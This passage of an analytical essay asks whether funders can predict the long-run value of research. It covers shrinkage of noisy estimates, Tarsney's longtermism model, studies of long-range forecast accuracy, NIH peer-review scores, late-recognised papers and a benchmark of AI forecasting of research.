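| Posterior estimate | 1 | 2 |

The reversal could be wrong, because the true values may differ from the posterior estimates. There's about a one-in-five chance that the long project is better.

A defender of the long project will say that the prior is too narrow, because the appeal of long-horizon research is that a few projects turn out to be worth far more than the rest. If the true values of long projects have a standard deviation of 10, D rises to 0.92 and the estimate shrinks only to about 9.2. The long project overtakes the short one once its prior standard deviation exceeds 1.5. A funder can estimate that standard deviation from past projects when the benefits arrive within a few decades, but there are no past projects to use when the benefits are thousands of years away.

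However, a funder can partly check its prior against the estimates its analysts produce. With a true spread of 1 and noise of 3, an estimate of 10 or more should turn up only about once in 1,300 projects. If such estimates arrive every month, either true values vary more than the funder assumed, which is a reason to trust the next high estimate more, or the estimates are noisier than assumed, which is a reason to trust it less.

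Shrinkage can leave most of the expected benefit in the far future, depending on how quickly the noise grows with distance. For example, a forecaster might predict a benefit of one unit a year for a million years and shrink each year's forecast separately. If the noise variance rises each year by a tenth of the prior variance, the total benefit shrinks to about 115 units, of which about 91 come after the first century. If the noise variance starts at a tenth of the prior variance and doubles every decade, the total is about 35 units, of which less than 0.2 come after the first century. A sceptic therefore needs to show that forecasts get worse very quickly, not just that they get worse.

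Choosing the best-looking option from a long list makes the problem worse. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the highest one is probably at the top partly because its error was favourable. If a hundred projects are equally good and the estimates all have a noise standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 2.5 units too high. If ten short projects with noise of 1 compete against ten long ones with noise of 3, and all have a true value of zero, a long project will rank first more than nine times in ten. A funder who ranks raw estimates will therefore tend to choose speculative work even when it's no better than the rest. Ranking the shrunken estimates corrects this, provided the prior is about right.

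### A benefit that lasts until something cancels it

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models a different source of unpredictability. He assumes that someone can put the world into a better state and asks how long the difference will last. Thornley's *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* describes the model's central comparison, between two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which produces 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is a research project aimed at preventing a pandemic that would destroy civilisation.

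Even if the research succeeds, its benefit may end early. Tarsney calls the events that would end it exogenous nullifying events. A later war could wipe out the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if the pandemic had happened, a new intelligent species might eventually have evolved, and from then on the world would have had a civilisation with or without the research. The benefit stops accumulating at the first such event. Tarsney assumes that the yearly chance of one, r, is constant starting a thousand years from now.

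If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, which Tarsney calls the steady state, the calculation is short:

Expected benefit = p × V ÷ r

Here *p* is the chance that the $1 million prevents the catastrophe, *V* is the value of civilisation per year, and 1/*r* is the average time until a nullifying event. If people instead settle other star systems, *V* grows roughly with the cube of time because they spread in every direction, so a long delay before the first nullifying event is worth much more. Halving *r* doubles the benefit in the steady state, but multiplies it by about sixteen under simple cubic growth.

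The research beats the public health work when *r* is below these levels:

| Scenario | Threshold for r, per year | Average wait for an event |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic growth, cautious assumptions | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Steady state, cautious assumptions | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Steady state, less cautious assumptions | 0.006 | 170 years |

Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is near the high end of plausible values, so the research probably wins under cubic growth. It probably loses in the cautious steady state, because an Earth-bound civilisation is unlikely to go 83 million years without a disaster. The less cautious version assumes that the $1 million reduces the near-term risk by at least one in ten billion, and that the future civilisation is worth at least a hundred times as much per year as today's.

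The last two thresholds differ so much mainly because they assume different values of *p*. Together they imply that, in the cautious version, spending $1 million has only about a one-in-50-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Changing that chance to one in ten billion raises the threshold 5,000-fold, and assuming a more valuable civilisation raises it another hundredfold. Neither probability is based on any record of what pandemic research achieves.

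In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model would not satisfy a real sceptic, because its nullifying events begin only after a thousand years and *p* already includes the assumption that present spending can affect whether humanity survives until then. Tarsney derived *p* by supposing that all of humanity's resources, spent on the problem for a thousand years, would improve the odds by 1%, and then scaling down to $1 million. Someone who doubts that people can foresee the results of their actions even ten years ahead will dispute that step. The objection is fair, although preventing a catastrophe in the next decade does give people a chance of surviving the following centuries.

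### Tiny probabilities

Tarsney is also uneasy about his more favourable results. Suppose someone gives cubic growth a one-in-a-thousand chance. They also think that, if it happens, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is at most one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance that people will build structures to capture the energy of whole stars, with the average star supporting at least 10 trillion trillion lives at a time. The research is then worth more than a hundred billion times as much as the public health work.

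If the last two conditions are independent, nearly all of that value comes from a future with about a one-in-a-trillion chance. With the cautious estimate of *p*, the chance that the grant both matters and leads to that future is about one in 50 trillion trillion. Many people suspect that expected value is a poor guide at such odds. Philosophers call these odds Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God. They call a willingness to stake everything on such odds fanaticism.

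Anyone who rejects gambles on tiny probabilities has to say how small a probability must be before it stops counting, and any exact cut-off looks arbitrary. But a funder doesn't need a general theory to test whether leaving out a single scenario with a one-in-a-trillion chance would reverse a ranking. If it would, the ranking depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody can check.

The case can also be tested without counting future generations. Friedman and colleagues suppose that 7 billion people have an average of 40 more years to live. They give the total as 28 billion years, but it should be 280 billion. With the corrected total, a $1 million project would match Tarsney's public health work if it had a one-in-28-million chance of preventing everyone's death in the near future.

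Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess for AI safety gives a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction for the same money, which falls short by a factor of almost four. With the 5% risk from the survey they cite, the chance rises to one in two million, well above the chance needed. If their effects simply add up, a thousand such projects would have a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing extinction, so the odds for a whole field aren't Pascalian. The weak point is again the untested guess about what the money would achieve, along with the assumption that the catastrophe would come while most people now alive were still living.

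### Is research one of the good cases?

Thorstad allows that the argument holds in a few cases. As the asteroid survey shows, such cases need an outcome that lasts, good evidence about the danger and a known way to reduce it. Most research has at best one or two of these. Researchers propose a study because they don't know what it will find, so good evidence about its effects is particularly hard to get.

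The long-run value of much research may also be modest even when it succeeds. On Bostrom's account, a discovery mostly gives people information sooner. In Tremlett's thread, the philosopher Toby Ord summarises a way to calculate the value of such an advance over the whole future. If humanity reaches every later milestone a year earlier but still comes to an end on the same date, it skips one year at today's level and gains one year at the level it would have reached by the end. That benefit may be large, but it doesn't become a million times larger just because the future lasts a million times longer. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year overall.

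Ord thinks that advancing progress is most likely to compete with reducing extinction risk when it speeds up some fields relative to others. For example, a vaccine method could prevent a permanent loss if it arrives before a dangerous virus, but not if it arrives a year after the pandemic. This gives research a way to have very large effects, but it makes the forecast harder, because the funder has to predict whether the method or the virus will come first and consider whether the work will speed up the danger as well as the defence.

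Thorstad doubts that AI safety research passes these tests. If the total risk of extinction is high, he argues, preventing one catastrophe mostly leaves people to die in another. If it's low, it will be hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some dangers come only once, such as the transition to AI far more capable than people. If humanity survives that transition, a benevolent system might then reduce the other risks. This answers part of Thorstad's dilemma if the transition is a single event and surviving it leaves people safer, but it doesn't show that any given research project makes survival more likely.

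The possibility of doing harm is harder to dismiss. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the AI industry more careful. Thorstad notes that many longtermists came to think that the company was not a strong advocate for safety, and the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute in late 2023. The money may have helped to build the systems they feared. One case can't show how often such efforts backfire, but it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size.

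Friederich distinguishes effects that would still happen if circumstances were slightly different from those that depend on countless details. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp in almost any weather, but whether a particular person exists decades later depends on an enormous number of coincidences. He argues that complex cluelessness does not fundamentally undermine attempts to do near-term good, but that serious attempts to shape the distant future are inherently hard to predict and so prone to backfire. His argument counts against Greaves's suggestion that people troubled by complex cluelessness should choose projects mainly for their long-term effects. It favours research whose benefits would survive many changes in circumstances, such as work on a vaccine for an existing disease.

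A funder can also pay for research into the uncertain questions themselves. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats complex cluelessness as a sign that a belief is fragile, meaning that further study would probably change it. Its example is the belief that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. The essay argues that people should spend more time on this question because the answer could matter more than the details that charities now measure. Greaves and MacAskill similarly want research to look for better options, which would help with unawareness. Thorstad replies that this works well when a few hours of reading would turn up the missing option, but he is concerned with gaps that are much harder to fill. Even the 2023 essay predicts that a decade of study would shift the best guess about growth but reduce the remaining uncertainty only a little.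 A funder could therefore move a great deal of money because of such a study, even though the new choice is not much more likely to be right than the old one.

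## How accurate have forecasts of ten years or more been?

Thorstad is mostly right to complain that people have tested few forecasts over even twenty or thirty years. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for such tests on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found only a few and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

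### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Muehlhauser suggests several readings of a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, and none fits the wording better than the others. The forecast failed if it meant one vaccine that protects against everything, but it was already true in 1964 if it meant vaccines against a number of common infections.

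Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when it's clear whether a forecast came true, the outcome may reveal little about the forecaster's skill. Most old forecasts come without probabilities, so it's hard to tell whether forecasters who were right half the time were suitably unsure, giving each forecast a 50% chance, or overconfident, giving each one 90%. Most also come without a baseline, such as what educated people expected at the time or what a simple extrapolation would have given, so it's hard to tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious. The forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as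 Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or funded even the most prominent exercises never went back to check the forecasts.

Funders' own forecasts can have the same faults. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly while preparing grants, and often left them vague because defining what mattered most to the decision would have taken too much effort.

### Technology forecasts

*The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable) to 5 (absurd), and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or better. About 45% passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to business computers and satellite television,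 and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They gave odds of up to five to one in favour of the 25 innovations on a second, "less likely" list, which implies that they thought each of the hundred innovations on their main list more than 83% likely. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the main list, but this could mean merely that they thought most of those innovations fairly likely. Muehlhauser adds that nobody knows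 how well other experts of 1967 would have done on the same list.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts of up to ten years met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, so a funder who cares about a deadline needs both.

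Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same research group. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports, on subjects from population to space travel, and could check 435 of them. About 35% of those passed the same test. This time, the success rate barely varied with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those over twenty years. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, more than twice the rate Fye and colleagues had found for long-range technology forecasts. Since both studies used the same test, much of the difference may come from which documents the researchers chose.

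Mullins concludes that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. Her figures support this for trend analysis, models and scenarios, but not for expert opinion, which succeeded only 17% of the time. Her statistical test could only detect whether a method was worse than guessing, so passing it isn't evidence that a method was better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

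Muehlhauser doesn't find the guessing baseline convincing. He also objects that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen, which can give odd results. The carbon dioxide forecast counts as a success because 2005 falls within the eight years allowed, even though the forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter. A population forecast could be within 1% of the truth and still fail if growth had almost stopped and the last 1% took another thirty years.

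Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report much better results. They collected 81 forecasts by five writers from the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored them for accuracy, giving an average of 0.76 out of 1. As in Albright's study, forecasts about handling information did better (0.87 on average) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65).

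These forecasts had an easier standard to meet. A technology counted if any developed country had a fully tested system, if a company was selling one, or if someone had put one into experimental use, however early in the period that happened. Kott and Perconti also left out the vaguest forecasts. The success rates in these studies, from 14% to 76%, therefore depend heavily on how the researchers chose and scored the forecasts.

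The military forecasts would have been less useful to a funder than their average accuracy suggests, because some of them contradict each other. Two forecasters expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons. A funder reading all three in 2000 would have had to decide whom to believe. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count the important technologies that all the forecasters missed. Those missed technologies matter a great deal to anyone looking for a neglected research direction.

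Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made during those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes themselves. Ranking research by its long-run impact requires both kinds of prediction.

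### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for studying political forecasts over much shorter periods and for identifying superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range probability forecasts. Muehlhauser reports that superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. Tetlock had earlier found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast five years ahead. People often cite this finding as evidence against long-range forecasting, but Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed.

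Tetlock had also asked a few experts to look much further ahead, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, published the results in 2023. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. On each topic, the study compared specialists with well-educated generalists. These are the average probabilities they gave over 25 years:

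| Topic and group | Events that happened | Events that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders, generalists | 41% | 14% |

Both groups could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but only the nuclear specialists did better than the generalists. On both topics, the forecasts were also more accurate than forecasts that gave every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

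*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, summarises the forecasts using AUC, or area under the curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a case that happened has a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about a case that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists reached 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders, the easiest task, forecasting five years ahead, gave 0.86, and accuracy fell to 0.75 over 25 years. The topic therefore mattered more than the distance in time, at least on these questions.

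The figure of 0.97 looks less secure because it is based on so few events. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan, which both held tests in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues say that someone who acted whenever a specialist gave at least a 30% chance would have caught 82% of nuclear events over five years, but the only such event was Pakistan's tests. The 82% comes from the eleven specialists who had made a five-year forecast of those tests, nine of whom gave them at least a 30% chance.

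Besides the small samples, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge crude measures of expertise, a probability scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and a schedule that allowed about a minute per country. They chose slow-moving variables, on which 5–25% of cases would change over 25 years, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. They admit that this meant asking easy questions in a calm period of history, and they don't claim that the results settle whether long-range forecasting works in general.

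Another test examined whether the specialists had been lucky. They gave Iran an average 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, and it hadn't done so by 2022. If it had, the specialists' lead over the generalists would have been slightly larger. In a hypothetical arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

Luck affects forecasters' scores more when the events are rare catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war would have reversed the result. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk could have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller, and one run of history isn't enough to tell which. Both groups put the chance over the next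 hundred years at about 40%.

The commentators mostly asked why expertise had helped on one topic but not the other. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, thought generalists underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, whereas understanding a border dispute takes less technical knowledge. Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of events are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Etel Solingen thought the generalists had paid too much attention to countries' need to defend themselves and too little to domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts partly fit this, since generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to nuclear proliferation in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia.

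Poast also objects that good predictions are conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that the NATO alliance would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so Poast thinks the forecast looks quite accurate. That is too generous. The forecast is untested, because nobody has seen what Europe would be like without NATO. Research funders constantly face the same problem, because a grant's counterfactual impact depends on what would have happened without it.

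### Trends and ideas nobody has had yet

Many of the successful forecasts were about things that already existed and were changing slowly or steadily, such as the cost of computing or a government's weapons programme. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, think that forecasts thirty years ahead will mostly rest on simple trend curves, and that some trends will certainly break. Wise found that predictions of no change were only about as accurate as predictions of change.

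Research funders often need to know what people will do with an idea that nobody has worked out yet, and trends help much less with that. One of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They were right about the result but left the method open. Someone choosing between satellite and optical fibre research in 1967 would have needed to know which would carry most of the traffic, and when.

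In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow, since we would have to know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, the forecaster has to describe a wheel, and by doing so invents it.

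The argument is strong against predictions of exactly what a discovery will be, but much weaker against predictions that someone will make one. In 1990, a mathematician with no idea how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could still have predicted that somebody would prove it, because the problem was already precisely stated. A funder can also estimate a project's chance of success from how often similar projects have succeeded, without knowing what this one will find.

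Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He objected to forecasts that new knowledge could prove wrong, which include forecasts of a great many trends. A much cheaper way to enrich uranium, for example, might have made the specialists' nuclear forecasts wrong. But his argument doesn't show how often such surprises happen, and on nuclear weapons, at least, none made the forecasts wrong in those 25 years.

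A funder can be fairly confident that people will still need vaccines when the virologist's ten-year project ends. It is much harder to predict whether other laboratories will use the new design method, because they will compare it with rival methods that nobody has invented yet. The funder could still estimate the chance from how often laboratories took up similar methods in the past. But every project of that kind would then get the same probability, so the forecasts would have an AUC of 0.5 even if that probability were exactly right on average.

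## Can anyone tell in advance which research will matter?

To choose between projects of the same kind, most funders rely on peer review, in which a panel of experts reads and scores the proposals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has kept its panels' scores for decades, and researchers have compared those scores with what the grants later produced.

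### What grant scores predict

In 2015 the economists Li and Agha published a study of 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints it with notes. Each grant application gets a percentile score that ranks it against the others its panel read that year, with 0 as the best. The NIH mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

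Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, degrees, past grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers from the grant, 15% fewer citations to them and 14% fewer patents that drew on the work. The difference was larger for the most cited papers, with 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. The panels evidently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

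A year later, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant from the more productive half had a better score than one from the less productive half only 54% of the time (AUC = 0.54). Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

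Both results can be true, because Li and Agha describe averages and Fang and colleagues describe how well a score predicts the fate of a single grant. In the reanalysis, each percentile point was worth 9.6 citations on average, so a grant with a score of 5 could expect 96 more than one with a score of 15. That is a third of the average in Li and Agha's sample, which was 291. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574, so a gap of 96 is small beside the ordinary differences between grants. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, their standard deviation is about 5.8 points, which gives:

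Correlation ≈ 9.6 × 5.8 ÷ 574 ≈ 0.10

Share of variance explained ≈ 0.10² ≈ 1%

Leaving out the worse scores usually weakens a correlation, because the remaining applications are more alike, but it seems to have mattered little here. Across the whole range of scores, and before any adjustments, Li and Agha found 19% fewer citations for each standard deviation by which the score worsened. That is about 54 citations, or again about 1% of the variance. The two teams disagree more about how accurate a prediction must be to be useful than about the data.

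Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects that the dispute arises because a few enormously cited grants dominate the raw counts that Fang and colleagues used. Clancy prefers logarithms, which give those grants less weight. But those few grants can't explain the low AUC, since taking logarithms doesn't move any grant from one half to the other. A better defence of the panels is that splitting grants into halves ignores the difference between a good paper and a famous one, and the scores were best at predicting famous ones. Grants with scores near 0 produced about twice as many papers in the top 0.1% as grants with scores near 10. Clancy still finds this unimpressive, and thinks a very accurate panel might have achieved a tenfold difference.

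Neither study can show what the rejected proposals would have produced. Li and Agha think it unlikely that the NIH systematically turns down the best work because, among the grants it funded, those with better scores had better results. Stronger evidence comes from 2009, when an economic stimulus gave the NIH $1.7 billion for proposals it would normally have rejected. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim, who found that 4% of these proposals led to a paper in the top 5% by citations, compared with 7% of those that the NIH funded as usual. The panels' usual choices were better on average, but if the NIH had funded equal numbers of both kinds, more than a third of the grants that led to such a paper would have been ones it normally turns down.

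Journal reviewers fail to spot influential papers too. In a sample of papers submitted to three leading medical journals, the journals had rejected all of the 14 that later received the most citations. Some reviewers may not be trying to predict impact. Teplitskiy and Bakanic, whose study Clancy also describes, read reviews from the *American Sociological Review* and found that only about 6% of the negative comments concerned the choice of topic. Most of the comments dealt with the soundness of the argument, gave a general impression or raised specific criticisms.

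*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) reviews 48 studies of whether funding decisions predict results. Most found some predictive power, but several suggested that panels can separate poor proposals from good ones but not good ones from excellent ones. This is a problem for a funder who can pay for only one proposal in ten and has to turn away many good ones.

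### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so the newest grants had only five years to collect them. Some papers take much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in 22 million papers. Their measure starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For every year up to that peak, they take the shortfall below the line, divide it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) and add up the results:

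B = sum over years of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of 0. If a paper has no citations until its tenth year and then gets 20, B is 90. If it has to wait until its fiftieth year for the same 20, B is 490. These are some of the fifteen papers with the highest values:

| Paper | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
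| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
| Wilson, on confidence intervals for a proportion | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", whose recognition comes late, and argue that delayed recognition isn't exceptional. Extreme cases are still rare, since only 1,000 of the 22 million papers scored about 318 or more on B, a measure of delayed recognition. For roughly 80% of those thousand, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, which a panel of specialists in the paper's own field would have been poorly placed to foresee. Applied work can also be recognized late. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the sleeping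 beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science are application-oriented.

The dates may be misleading. Citations to eleven of the top fifteen papers began to rise sharply between 1997 and 2007, perhaps partly because of online searching or changes in how scientists cite old methods. Citations are also a poor guide to when people began to use a result, because authors often stop citing a method once everyone knows it.

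A long delay can also mean that making a discovery early mattered little, as with the matrix theorem behind Google's search engine. The recipe for graphitic oxide became popular after 2004, when physicists found a practical way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. If hardly anyone needed the recipe before then, a chemist could have worked it out in 2005 with little loss. A funder who foresaw all those citations in 1958 might still have been right to spend the money on something else.

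### Betting on people

Even funders who judge scientists instead of projects may not be able to predict when a scientist will produce their most influential work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), reconstructed thousands of careers and measured each paper by its citations after ten years. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one in chemistry for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

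Sinatra and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

Citations after ten years = Q × p

Here *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while *p* is the potential of a particular project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. Log *Q* has a variance of 0.21 and log *p* has a variance of 0.93, and the two are uncorrelated. So in this model only about 18% of the variation between papers comes from who wrote them.

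By the same figures, a funder would have to see many papers before trusting a scientist's record. The shrinkage formula gives D = 0.18 after one paper, so a single hit is mostly luck. After twenty papers, D rises to 0.82 and the average is a fairly reliable guide to *Q*. By then, however, the scientist is no longer young, and the newest papers will take another ten years to collect their citations.

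This finding shows only that a paper's place in the sequence doesn't help predict its success, not that nobody can tell a good project from a bad one. A well-informed reader might still pick out the best paper from its contents, because *p* covers everything that differs between one person's papers, including how sensibly the problem was chosen.

A scientist's most-cited papers don't come in a completely random order. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that the two most-cited papers of a career were 1.57 times as likely to come one after the other as chance would predict. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, which typically lasted about four years and could begin at any point in a career. Funders might therefore benefit from backing someone straight after a big success, but the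 streak could end before the grant does. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found another exception to random order when academics' careers were lined up by the date of tenure, or permanent appointment, which suggests that incentives can affect when the best work appears.

Some apparent success in predicting careers comes from the choice of measure. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tested a published formula for forecasting it, which seemed to explain about 75% of the variation fifteen years ahead. But an h-index can never fall, so the future value already contains the present one. If each year's gain were pure chance, the correlation between the value after *t* years and the value *s* years later would still be:

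Correlation = √(t ÷ (t + s))

For a scientist ten years into a career, that gives 0.82 for a five-year forecast with no skill. The formula did much worse when Penner and colleagues used it to forecast only future gains, and it was least accurate for young researchers, whose future matters most to a hiring committee.

### Tracing technologies back to their sources

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to settle the value of basic research by working backwards from finished technologies. Project Hindsight, for the Department of Defense, examined 20 weapons systems and identified roughly 700 advances that had made them possible. Its analysts classified 91% of these as technology and 9% as science, and attributed only 0.3%, about two advances, to research with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation, which mainly supports basic research, then paid for a study, TRACES (Technology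 in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its researchers traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, and classified about 70% of the key events as research not directed at a practical goal.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight concentrated on about 20 years after the Second World War, while TRACES went back much further and found that the basic research behind an innovation was most active 20 to 30 years before it. A study with a 20-year window would miss most of that research. The teams also chose different kinds of technology and had to decide what counted as a key event, and each reached the conclusion that suited its sponsor.

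Even if TRACES was right about the origins of its five innovations, it has the same weakness as Flexner's story about Maxwell. Both start with successes and leave out the research that led nowhere.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, avoided that problem by making forecasts for about 100,000 research topics at once. A topic counted as a success if its share of the world's papers grew by more than 8% a year for three years. Only about 1.5% of topics with at least 20 papers did so. The forecasters scored themselves with a measure from weather forecasting:

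Critical Success Index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

Their target, which came from a US intelligence research programme, was 25%. If 100 topics are about to take off and a forecaster names 150 and gets 50 right, the forecaster has 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses. The score is the hits divided by the total of all three, which is 50 out of 200, or 25%. A forecaster who named 150 topics at random would get about two right.

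Klavans and colleagues beat the target in six of nine broad fields, though only after leaving out the smallest topics. The most useful signs were that a topic was at its peak and that most of its papers were recent. This is good evidence that short-term momentum in research is predictable. But a funder looking for neglected topics might avoid fast-growing ones, because many other people are already moving into them.

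### What AI models can predict

Language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, can read far more papers than any panel. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, built a set of forecasting tests from 98,000 papers on AI. Methods could learn from papers that appeared between October 2023 and September 2024, and had to predict features of those from the following year. Here are three of the seven tasks:

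| Task | Simple baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank papers by citations in their first year (correlation, where 1 is perfect) | 0.46, from title and abstract | 0.53 |
| Predict changes in topics' shares of papers (variance explained) | 15%, from extending past trends | 17% |
| Write the title and abstract of a future paper (similarity, from 1 to 10) | 4.3, from copying a paper it builds on | 5.9 |

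The best result on citations came from an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own methods. Ajith and colleagues used only simple statistics for the topic trends, so the 17% figure doesn't measure what a language model could do. In the writing task, the best system was an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that could search the earlier literature. It was also given the list of papers that had most influenced the real authors, a large hint that a funder looking a year ahead would not have.

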